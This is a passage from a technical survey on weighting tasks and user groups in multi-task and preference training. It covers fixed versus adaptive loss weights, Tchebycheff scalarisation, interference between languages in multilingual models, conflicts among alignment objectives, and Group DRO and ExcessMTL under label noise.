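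They then trained models with GradNorm, MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL and random weights. The results all fell on the curve that fixed weights had already traced. In most runs the adaptive weights barely changed, so these methods were close to fixed weighting in practice. Replacing Chinese with German gave much the same result.

Romanian was different because it had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. The usual trade-off appeared on the training data but not on new text, where the same fixed split of roughly 30–70 gave the best results in both languages. The adaptive methods stayed near equal weights and did much worse. This experiment is the closest to the case of a small user group with little data, and it suggests that the group's weight also affects how badly the model overfits to its few examples.

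Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues both found that adaptive methods don't beat fixed weights, but they disagree about equal weights. Xin and colleagues think the fixed weights have to be chosen carefully. On the street scenes, most of their best models gave the task with the larger loss a weight below 0.2.

The 2022 tests also show how earlier papers could have reported gains that weren't real. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Changing which three they tried altered the best result six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with a different random seed. A slightly under-tuned baseline can therefore make a new method look better than it is. Published error rates on the face benchmark ranged from 8.7% to 10.0% for the plain sum and from 8.3% to 10.8% for MGDA, so a reader could cite published results in favor of either one.

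Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues gained more by using the same computing time to train a model four times as deep, which improved performance in both languages at every weighting. A larger model may likewise help every user group when limited capacity is the problem.

### What fixed weights cannot reach

When every task's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some fixed weighting leads to each Pareto-optimal model. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Suppose a developer can choose among three models:

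| Model | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are Pareto optimal. With a weight of $w$ on task 1 and $1-w$ on task 2, the weighted sums are $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. The smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is never above 0.5, so no weighting selects C. Maximin, however, would choose C, since its worst loss is 0.6 and the others' is 1. If C's losses were both 0.4, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Weighted sums miss C because it lies above the straight line between A and B, in a dent in the front (the set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs).

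Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that such dents occur even in very simple networks. They studied two-layer linear networks whose tasks share a hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, all tasks can reach their best losses at once, and any positive weights achieve this. With fewer units, the tasks compete. With only one unit, fixed weights can reach the whole front exactly when the signs of the tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. If the ideal predictions point in random directions, the probability that such flips exist shrinks roughly exponentially in the square of the number of tasks.

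Hu and colleagues then trained one-unit networks to predict three torques in a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random weightings. The models clustered around solutions that did well on only one or two of the three tasks. MGDA found balanced models that none of the weightings had produced. However, the networks were extremely small, and the proof covers only linear models with either one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues say they do not dispute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, but they argue that the convex theory can't explain why fixed weights do so well in modern networks.

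Randomising between models removes the dents, and Hu and colleagues propose it as a remedy. If a system uses model A half the time and model B the other half, its average loss is 0.5 on both tasks, which beats C. The drawback for users is that each group would get ideal answers half the time and the worst ones otherwise.

Language models already choose their responses at random, which may make fixed weights more effective for them. If two models are trained with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, a system that picks one of them at random for each prompt gets the average of their rewards, with a penalty no larger than the average of theirs. The front of best trade-offs therefore can't curve inward. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that for this kind of objective, under some regularity conditions, varying the fixed weights reaches the entire front. The guarantee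 is weaker in practice because a real network may not be able to represent every such mixture, and training may not find the best model for a given weighting.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

A developer can also reach a model like C by replacing the weighted sum with a weighted maximum. Tchebycheff scalarisation looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_i\;\lambda_i\,\big(\ell_i(\theta)-z_i^*\big)$$

where $z_i^*$ is the lowest loss any available model could reach on task $i$ (in practice, often a value slightly below it), and $\lambda_i$ sets how much a shortfall on that task counts. In the example, both ideal losses are 0. With equal values of $\lambda$, the largest weighted gap is 0.5 for A and B and 0.3 for C, so C wins. It keeps winning for any $\lambda_1$ between 0.375 and 0.625. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, cite a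 theorem that this method can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal model, meaning every model that no other model beats on all tasks at once.

When the tasks are user groups, the gap $\ell_i-z_i^*$ is group $i$'s regret, so equal values of $\lambda$ minimise the largest regret. Like a rule based on excess risk, this method gives no extra weight to a group whose loss is already as low as it can get, but only if the developer has a good estimate of each group's lowest attainable loss.

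It also trains slowly, because the maximum has no gradient where two tasks tie and training tends to swing between them. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the error a developer will accept. Lin, Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum with the smooth function

$$\mu\log\sum_i e^{\lambda_i(\ell_i-z_i^*)/\mu}$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $\mu\log m$ for $m$ tasks. For convex problems, the number of steps then grows only with the inverse of the error. The gradient of this function is a weighted sum of the task gradients, in which a larger gap brings a larger weight. With $\mu=0.1$ and equal $\lambda$, a task whose weighted gap is 0.3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a task at 0.1. The weights adapt during training, but the developer has stated the priorities beforehand.

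Results in reinforcement learning have fallen short of the theorem. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Tchebycheff method found several trade-offs that weighted sums missed, but it still didn't recover the whole front with 11 different weightings. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes failures of several nonlinear objectives, including one whose training signal was too noisy for the algorithm to control.

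### Later tests on language models

Newer experiments support a narrower version of the 2022 findings. Adaptive methods don't reliably beat well-chosen fixed weights, but they can beat poorly chosen ones and may remove the need to search for good weights. *AutoScale* (2025) identifies the effort this search takes as the main open problem for fixed weights.

The evidence on mixing training data for language models is divided. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that no existing method consistently beat an equal mix of sources on average. Some were worse by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The methods made reasonable assumptions about how losses depend on the mix, but estimated the details of that relationship badly. The paper's own method, also called Aioli, estimates those details from the training run itself. It beat the equal mix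 on all six datasets, though by only 0.27 points on average and with small models of 160 million parameters.

*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. In a one-billion-parameter model trained on English and Hindi, its adaptive mix raised average accuracy on later tasks by 7.1% and reached the baseline's accuracy 1.9 times faster. The comparison covered equal, preset and previously learned mixes, so a full search over fixed mixes might have done as well. The paper also found that gradients from different sources rarely conflicted in models of this size. When sources don't conflict, the weights mostly affect how fast the model learns, so these gains are weak evidence about groups that want opposite answers.

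Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, trained small transformers both to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate the grids. The average of the two accuracies was 0.814 for the plain sum of the losses, 0.815 for a version of GradNorm, 0.820 for a version of PCGrad and 0.694 for MGDA. Suppressing gradient conflict didn't improve the trade-off. A fixed weighting based on the number of tokens in each task scored only 0.614, so fixed weights can also perform badly.

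Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for adaptive weights in preference-style training, in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly, and argue that fixed weights waste effort on goals the model has already mastered. In their main experiment, a method that adjusts the weights using gradients beat three fixed weightings on all three goals. But those weightings gave accuracy a weight of between 0.25 and 0.5, a much narrower search than Xin and colleagues ran. Their other method gave mixed results. With one training algorithm, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% when the weights favored accuracy, but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.8% when the weights were balanced. That method multiplies the whole reward by a common factor, which leaves the relative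 weights unchanged, so its gains can't come from better balancing.

The SURF result shows that the front can be free of dents even when rewards depend on a language model's parameters in a non-convex way. Lu and colleagues also argue that this non-convexity means fixed weights must miss some trade-offs, but that doesn't follow.

### Choosing weights openly for user groups

If fixed weights produce the same models as adaptive methods, choosing an adaptive method partly means choosing whose preferences count for more. Xin and colleagues found that MGDA ranked above GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, and below them when both languages counted equally. Similarly, a developer has to decide how much each user group matters before judging which balancing method is best. A developer who uses GradNorm makes that decision indirectly, through $\alpha$, while one who sets fixed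 weights can publish and defend them.

People affected by the choice of weights need to see each group's resulting loss as well as the weights, because equal changes in weight can have very unequal effects, as Jiang, Huang and Chen show. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite preferences, raising group 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases group 2's loss by 0.22, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that loss by 0.69.

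Training at several weightings also helps a developer find out why a group's loss is high. If the loss falls when the group's weight rises and the other groups' losses barely change, the group was undertrained. If the other groups' losses rise as its own falls, the groups are competing. If the group's loss hardly moves at any weight, more weight won't help, and the other groups' results show how much it would hurt them. The drawback is that this takes many runs. Five groups with weights in steps of 10% have 126 possible weightings, or 756 runs with six learning rates. With that many groups, an adaptive method that needs a single run is attractive even if it does no better than the best fixed weights.

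These results do not settle what happens to the worst-off group. The two-language experiments show each task's result separately, but the experiments with 40 or 50 tasks mostly report averages. On the face benchmark, raising one attribute's accuracy by 10 points would raise the average by only 0.25 points. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the models that fixed weights missed were the balanced ones, which a maximin rule is most likely to favour.

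*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method, for training language models on several tasks. Compared with the standard version at equal weights, it raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points and kept average accuracy competitive. Besides reweighting tasks, the method corrects for differences in how often their prompts contribute to training. A prompt contributes nothing when all its sampled answers get the same reward, which happens more often in some tasks than in others. A task's share of the training signal can therefore be well below its assigned weight, and the method adjusts for this when it selects examples.

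Putting all the weight on the worst task failed because training focused on one task at a time and neglected the rest. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues therefore also consider how quickly each task is improving, and give more weight to tasks that score low and have stopped improving. This works if those tasks can still improve. A user group whose preferences the model can't satisfy would also score low and stop improving, so it would keep gaining weight and leave less for the other groups.

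## Negative transfer among languages and among alignment objectives

Giving one group more weight harms the others most when the groups interfere with each other. The best large-scale evidence on interference comes from multilingual models, which resemble models with many user groups. One model may serve hundreds of languages, a few of which supply most of the text. Experiments on alignment objectives, such as helpfulness and brevity, are more directly related to user preferences but much smaller.

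### Temperature sampling

Developers of multilingual models usually weight languages by choosing how often training draws text from each one. In temperature sampling, a language with $D_i$ examples gets the share

$$p_i=\frac{D_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j D_j^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, each language's share of training equals its share of the data. As $T$ grows, the shares become more equal.

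Suppose one language has 99 million sentences and another has 1 million, and training draws 100 million sentences in total. At $T=1$, the model trains on each sentence about once. At $T=5$, the languages' weights are $0.99^{1/5}=0.998$ and $0.01^{1/5}=0.398$, which normalize to shares of 71.5% and 28.5%. The model then goes through the small language's sentences more than 28 times and leaves more than a quarter of the large language's sentences unused. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) tried $T=5$ to reduce interference, and that value became a common choice.

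A trainer could instead keep drawing the small language 1% of the time and multiply its loss by 28.5, while multiplying the large language's loss by 0.72. The average gradient would be the same, but individual steps would vary more. With 100 sentences per step, about 37% of steps would include no sentence from the small language. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that drawing a small language more often (upsampling) makes training converge faster than raising its loss weight, but carries a higher risk of overfitting. Their method, Cooldown, upsamples small languages heavily at first, then gradually less.

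### When languages interfere

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested how well the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They called this the curse of multilinguality. Widening the network let a 30-language model match the 7-language one, but an even wider 100-language model still did worse, which the researchers attributed to a vocabulary too small for so many languages.

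Adding languages also reduces each language's share of the training examples, so these results don't separate a lack of capacity from a lack of data. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, varied the possible causes one at a time. They measured interference as a relative version of regret, comparing the shared model's loss on a language with the loss of a model trained on that language alone.

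Interference between languages depended most on the size of the model, the amount of data in the language, and the language's share of all the data. For example, Spanish had 15.2 million sentence pairs, a fifth of the total in one experiment. It suffered severe interference in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and none in a model with 176 million, and in a model with 704 million it did clearly better than when trained alone. Similarity between languages mattered much less. With all its data, Spanish did about equally well whether it shared a model with French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. French helped noticeably more than Chinese only when the researchers cut Spanish to 118,000 pairs.

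Shaham and colleagues also trained models on 15 languages at different temperatures. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English into Czech, the language with the most training data, and into Hindi, which had only 306,000 sentence pairs. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

| Parameters | Language | Trained alone | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
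| 11 million | Czech | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 11 million | Hindi | 6.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| 176 million | Czech | 23.1 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 21.1 |
| 176 million | Hindi | 4.0 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 704 million | Czech | 22.9 | 23.4 | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| 704 million | Hindi | 3.8 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

Raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 5 increases Hindi's share of training from 0.16% to about 4% and cuts Czech's from 27% to 11%. In the smallest model, this change improves Hindi by 7.1 points but worsens Czech by 2.2. In the 176-million model, Hindi benefits from $T=2$, but raising the temperature further to $T=5$ worsens results for both languages. In the largest model, Hindi does best with no upsampling.

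More upsampling probably stops helping Hindi because of overfitting, since larger models can memorise its 306,000 examples more easily. Models trained only on Hindi also get worse as they get larger. But the best temperature differs among small languages. Gujarati had even less data, yet its score in the largest model rose from 10.3 at $T=1$ to 13.0 at $T=5$. A trainer therefore has to check each small group on new examples.

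### How much capacity another language needs

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated the cost of adding languages from 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on a language $t$ with

$$L=L_\infty+A\,K^{\phi}N^{-\alpha}+B\,K^{\psi}D_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the floor on the loss, $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D_t$ is the amount of training text in language $t$. They found $\phi=0.11$, which means that covering more languages requires a larger model. They also found $\psi=-0.04$, so each language needs slightly less of its own text as others are added, because it benefits from them.

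According to this formula, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without raising the loss needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. The languages share some of what they need, so each requires 32% less text, but training still takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hurts each of the others. Languages with the same script interfered less on average, but the effects were often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (the correlation was −0.11). The same could be true of user groups, so a developer would have to test the effect in both directions.

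A mixture-of-experts model can add capacity without adding computation per token (a word or part of a word), because it contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, measuring loss on the same 12 languages and keeping the amount of text in each of the 12 the same. Training on 200 languages raised the average loss on those 12 by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in a model with 32 experts, an 83% smaller increase. In two repetitions at one model size, the increase was 83% and 66% smaller.

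Their other main result is that the average loss can recover while most languages remain worse off. They expanded a model's coverage from 50 languages to 200 and asked how much computation would undo the damage to the original 50. With 1.92 times the original computation, the average loss over those 50 returned to its old level, but 32 of them were still worse off than before. With 2.32 times, none were. A utilitarian developer could therefore stop at 1.92 times, but one who had promised that no existing group would lose would need about a fifth more computation.

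Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found much less interference. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% of the data while increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. With temperature sampling, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

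These results are compatible with the others. The amount of English text stayed the same throughout, and in natural proportions the rarest languages add too little text to compete much with it. When temperature sampling gives them more text, the loss on English starts to rise. The comparison measures only the effect on English, so it doesn't show how well the model learned the 400th language. In a separate experiment, Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages instead of all at once, but the final losses on languages other than English were about the same. Changing the order of training data from different groups may therefore do little to reduce interference.

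### Capacity, similarity and label noise

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, explain when joint training helps in terms of capacity, task similarity and label noise. In their simplest model, every task predicts its labels $y_i$ from data $X_i$. All tasks share a matrix $B$ with $r$ columns, each has its own output weights $A_i$, and training minimises

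$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\lVert X_iBA_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

If $r$ is at least the number of tasks $k$, the model can give every task the solution it would have found alone. The tasks then neither hurt nor help each other, which is a disadvantage for tasks with little data. With a smaller $r$, the tasks have to share, which can help or hurt them.

When two tasks share a model, it helps if their ideal solutions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, point in similar directions, but this isn't enough. In one simulation, the solutions pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96. Joint training helped the target task when both tasks' data varied along the same directions, but when the data varied along different directions, it hurt the target until the other task had many more examples. The same could happen with two user groups that share most of their tastes but ask about different subjects.

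Wu, Zhang and Ré also prove that, with enough data from task 1, the relative error in the shared solution for task 2 is at most

$$6c+\frac{1}{1-3c}\cdot\frac{\lVert\varepsilon_2\rVert}{\lVert X_2\theta_2\rVert},\qquad c=\kappa(X_2)\sin(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

provided that $c$ is no more than 1/3. Here $\varepsilon_2$ is the noise in task 2's labels, and $\kappa(X_2)$ measures how unevenly its data cover different directions. More data from task 1 cannot remove either term of this bound. The first depends on how much the tasks differ and the second on task 2's own noise.

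Noise in one task can also harm another. If two tasks have the same ideal solution but only the second has noisy labels, raising the first task's weight brings the shared solution closer to the correct one. Wu, Zhang and Ré built a weighting method on this idea. It finds the main directions the tasks have in common and gives less weight to tasks that fit them poorly. They tested it on pairs of diagnoses from chest X-rays after replacing 20% of one diagnosis's labels with random ones. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model separates positive from negative cases, was on average 1.0 point higher than that of equal weights and 0.4 points higher than that of uncertainty weighting.

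This method would be risky for user groups because an unusual preference can look like noise. Suppose nine groups have the same ideal solution and a tenth group's ideal solution is at right angles to it. If the method keeps only one common direction, it gives the tenth group zero weight, even though that group's labels contain no noise.

Sharing one model across tasks can help some tasks and harm others. In an experiment on six text-classification tasks, a shared model averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for separate models. Accuracy on one set of film reviews rose from 76.4% to 96.0%, but accuracy at classifying types of question, a task quite unlike the others, fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

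### Conflicts among alignment objectives

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a developer can predict such conflicts before training. They paired helpfulness with several other objectives. For each pairing, they computed a conflict rate, which is the share of response pairs, excluding ties, on which the two objectives favour different responses. They also generated answers with the reference model, scored them on both objectives with a reward model, and calculated the correlation between the two scores.

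They then trained language models with 7 billion parameters using Multi-Objective DPO, which replaces the quantity inside DPO's $\log\sigma$ with

$$z=\frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d-(1-w)m\big)$$

The weight on helpfulness is $w$. The margin $d$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the more helpful response, compared with the reference model, and $m$ is that response's advantage on the other objective. If the more helpful response is worse on the other objective, $m$ is negative, which makes $z$ larger, so training pushes less strongly towards that response.

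Human annotators scored the first dataset, HelpSteer, while the language model GPT-4 scored the second, UltraFeedback. The last column of the table gives the weights at which Tsoi and Dönmez consider both objectives improved over the reference model.

| Dataset | Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | every weight |
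| HelpSteer | Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | every weight |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 weights |
| HelpSteer | Longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 weights |
| HelpSteer | Concision | 77.4% | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | none |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | none |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | none |

On HelpSteer, the conflict rate predicted the results well. Correctness and helpfulness rarely conflicted and improved together at every weight. Concision and helpfulness usually conflicted, and low values of $w$ made answers shorter while high values made them more helpful. The count of "none" for concision is slightly too strict by average scores, because concision and helpfulness were both better than the reference at $w=0.4$. But helpfulness rose only from 0.621 to 0.628, which could easily be chance.

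The forecasts failed on UltraFeedback, where the correlations were high but every model scored worse than the reference on the second objective. Most of these models gave very long, repetitive answers. Some averaged over 900 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference. Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with settings that discourage repetition. The answers became 59% shorter on average, and scores on both objectives rose by more than 0.1.

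With these settings, honesty and instruction-following, along with helpfulness, scored above the reference on average at every weight. So did complexity and longer answers on HelpSteer, where the new settings raised the trained models' helpfulness scores at every weight. Truthfulness still scored below the reference at every weight, and concision still traded off against helpfulness. The apparent conflict on UltraFeedback was therefore largely, though not entirely, associated with length and repetition. The new settings also changed the wording and content of the answers, and the same reward model scored both versions, so it is unclear whether the answers improved or the reward model just penalizes repetition. Each result also comes from a single training run.

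For objectives that do conflict, Tsoi and Dönmez tried to avoid training a new model at every weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness. They instead averaged the parameters of the two trained models whose weightings were closest to the one they wanted. On average across both scores, the averaged model was closer to a directly trained model than the nearest existing model was, but neither matched direct training reliably. A developer with a few trained models could use averaging to explore compromises between groups, then train a new model at the weighting they choose.

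### Predicting conflict between user groups

A developer could calculate the same conflict rate for two user groups by asking both to judge the same pairs of responses. But inconsistent labeling creates some disagreement even between groups with identical tastes. If both groups prefer the same response in each pair but each label matches that preference only 85% of the time, their labels will differ on 25.5% of pairs ($2\times0.85\times0.15$). If their tastes were exactly opposed, the labels would differ on 74.5%. The developer should therefore use disagreement within each group as a baseline, because only disagreement above it suggests a conflict between the groups.

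Extra capacity can remove such a conflict only if the model can identify which group it is serving. In the translation experiments, Shaham and colleagues added a tag for the target language to every sentence. Without that tag, the correct output for the same English sentence might be in Czech or Hindi, and even a larger model could not determine which. Extra capacity also would not help in the earlier example of two groups that always prefer opposite answers if the model could not identify the group. Methods that adjust conflicting gradients, such as Nash-MTL, FairGrad and MGDA-Decoupled, cannot provide this information either.

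Even a group label may not be enough for a very small group. Shaham and colleagues suggest that when one language has far more data than another, training does too little to make the model use the language tag. Some upsampling could help the model learn what a small group's label means, even if the group's preferences are easy to satisfy once the model has learned it.

A developer should also read the models' answers before changing any group's weight. On UltraFeedback, honesty scored below the reference at every weight Tsoi and Dönmez tried, and rose above it only when they changed how the models generated their answers. Someone who saw only the original scores might have concluded that honesty was losing out to helpfulness and given honesty more weight.

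## ExcessMTL: balancing when one task's labels are noise

Random labels are the simplest case of a loss that extra weight cannot lower. He et al. corrupted the labels of one task and tested several balancing methods, including their own, ExcessMTL. ExcessMTL weights tasks by estimated excess risk instead of loss. Most of the other methods moved weight to the corrupted task, and performance on the correctly labelled tasks got worse.

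### Group DRO's update rule

One of the tested methods, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), reacts to high losses especially strongly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, designed it for classifiers that do well on average but fail on rare groups, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. Its goal is the model whose highest group loss is lowest. Group DRO gives each group a weight $q_g$ and updates it by the rule

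$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size. The model then takes a training step on the weighted losses. Because every update multiplies the previous weight, a lasting gap compounds. If one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's and $\eta$ is 0.01, the ratio of their weights grows about 148-fold in 1,000 updates. Under GradNorm, a constant gap produces a constant ratio between the targets.

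Group DRO works well when the worst group can improve. The waterbird dataset had 4,795 training images, only 56 of them in the smallest group. With strong regularisation, Group DRO classified 84.6% of the worst group's test images correctly, compared with 21.3% for training on the average loss. With ordinary regularisation, both methods fitted nearly every training example. All the training losses then approached zero, so Group DRO had little basis for reweighting the groups. On a dataset of faces, both methods classified 41.1% of the worst group's test images correctly under these conditions.

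Suppose one user group's preference labels are completely random. The lowest expected loss for this group is $\log 2$, about 0.693, which is also every group's loss before DPO training begins. No model can bring the highest group loss below 0.693, so the untrained reference model is already optimal by Group DRO's criterion, even though the other groups could gain a great deal from training. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which applies the worst-group idea to user groups, faces the same problem.

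*Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) describes how worst-task training gets stuck on a task much harder than the others. In its toy example, the model chooses a point on a plane, and each task's loss is the squared distance to that task's own point. Most of these points lie close together, but one is far away, and the model cannot enter a circle of radius 1.25 around it. Group DRO, a worst-task method, moves to the edge of this circle and stops. It could move along the edge towards the other tasks' points without increasing the distant task's loss, but its objective doesn't reward that.

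Their alternative, Lookahead-DRO, predicts how a small training step on each task would change every task's loss. It then picks the weights that minimize the highest loss after the step, choosing the most even weights if there is a tie. When the worst task has converged, its gradient is zero and the weights don't affect the highest loss, so the method trains on all tasks equally. In practice, gradients are estimated from small batches of examples, so they are rarely exactly zero. Michel and colleagues found that this noise made the weights fluctuate wildly, so they had to update the weights gradually.

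### From loss to excess risk

Another remedy is to subtract each task's floor before comparing tasks. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show the difference with two data sources. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and pays the squared error:

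| Prediction | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A worst-case rule based on loss chooses 0.6 because its highest loss on either source is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for a prediction of 0.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the constant source by 0.21. A rule based on excess risk compares each prediction's loss with the lower of the two losses on that source. The largest excess is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so this rule chooses 0.3.

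Minimizing the largest excess risk can also select a bad model. In Agarwal and Zhang's counterexample, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two sources, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second model looks clearly better, but the rule picks the first. The lowest available losses on the two sources are 0 and 0.4, so the largest excess risk is 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second. A model that does extremely well on one source can set a baseline for that source that no reasonable compromise comes near.

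Nobody knows a task's floor in advance, so ExcessMTL estimates the distance to it from the shape of the loss. Near the current parameters $\theta_t$, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the task's loss as

$$\ell(\theta)\approx\ell(\theta_t)+g^\top(\theta-\theta_t)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_t)^\top H(\theta-\theta_t)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. At the bottom of this curve, $\theta^*$, the gradient is zero, so $g+H(\theta^*-\theta_t)=0$ and therefore $\theta_t-\theta^*=H^{-1}g$. Substituting this into the expansion gives

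$$\ell(\theta_t)-\ell(\theta^*)\approx g^\top H^{-1}g-\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g=\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g$$

The formula's result doesn't depend on the minimum loss, because adding a constant to a loss changes neither its slope nor its curvature. For example, the one-parameter loss $2(\theta-3)^2+0.6$ has a minimum of 0.6. At $\theta=4$ the loss is 2.6 and the gradient and second derivative are both 4, so the formula gives an excess risk of 2, which is exactly how far the loss is above its minimum.

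The Hessian of a neural network is too large to compute, so He and colleagues replace it with a running total of past gradients. Without the factor of one half, the estimate for task $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_i=\sum_k\frac{g_{i,k}(t)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}g_{i,k}(\tau)^2}}$$

where $k$ runs over the shared parameters. All tasks start with equal weights, and each training step then goes as follows:

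1. Compute each task's gradient on the shared parameters and estimate its excess risk.
2. Multiply the task's weight by $e^{\eta\hat{\mathcal E}_i}$, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Update the shared parameters with the weighted sum of the gradients, and each task's own parameters with that task's gradient alone.

Apart from the estimate, this rule is the same as Group DRO's. When tasks use different kinds of loss, ExcessMTL also divides each estimate by its value early in training, much as GradNorm does with losses. These early values can depend heavily on the network's random starting point, so He and colleagues average them over the first three passes through the data and keep the task weights fixed during those passes.

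### What happened when one task's labels were noisy

The main experiments used three image datasets. MultiMNIST places two handwritten digits in one image, and the tasks are to recognise each digit. Office-Home has 15,500 images of 65 kinds of object in four styles, each treated as a task: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. NYUv2 shows indoor scenes, and the tasks are to label their parts, estimate depth and estimate surface normals. He and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones in one task per dataset: the second digit, the product photographs and the scene labels. The test labels stayed correct.

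On MultiMNIST, training can only slightly reduce the noisy task's loss. If 80% of the labels are replaced with a random digit, the correct digit still appears 28% of the time and each wrong one 8%. The lowest possible expected loss is then about 2.18, compared with 2.30 for random guessing. The clean task's loss can fall from 2.30 to nearly zero, so equalising the two losses would keep the clean task close to random guessing.

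At this noise level, GradNorm and Group DRO quickly moved most of the weight to the noisy task. MGDA and IMTL also gave it more weight at first, but later returned to nearly equal weights. All four methods lost accuracy on the clean digit, whose weight fell to zero in extreme cases. ExcessMTL put most of its weight on the clean digit, where accuracy stayed almost flat as the noise increased. Without noise, all the methods did well, so ExcessMTL gained robustness without a visible loss in performance.

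Results on the other datasets were similar. When every product label in Office-Home was random, all the adaptive methods except ExcessMTL failed completely. On NYUv2, ExcessMTL did best on depth and surface normals. In another experiment, a network predicted seven torques of a robot arm, two of which had noisy labels, and the older adaptive methods again increased the weight on the noisy tasks.

Equal weights had a mixed record. They came close to ExcessMTL on MultiMNIST and did well on the robot arm. On Office-Home, most adaptive methods beat them when labels were noisy. On NYUv2, they left surface normals undertrained even without noise, because that task's loss was much smaller than the others. Rescaling the losses might have fixed this. Equal weights do limit the damage from noise, because one noisy task among four gets only a quarter of the weight.

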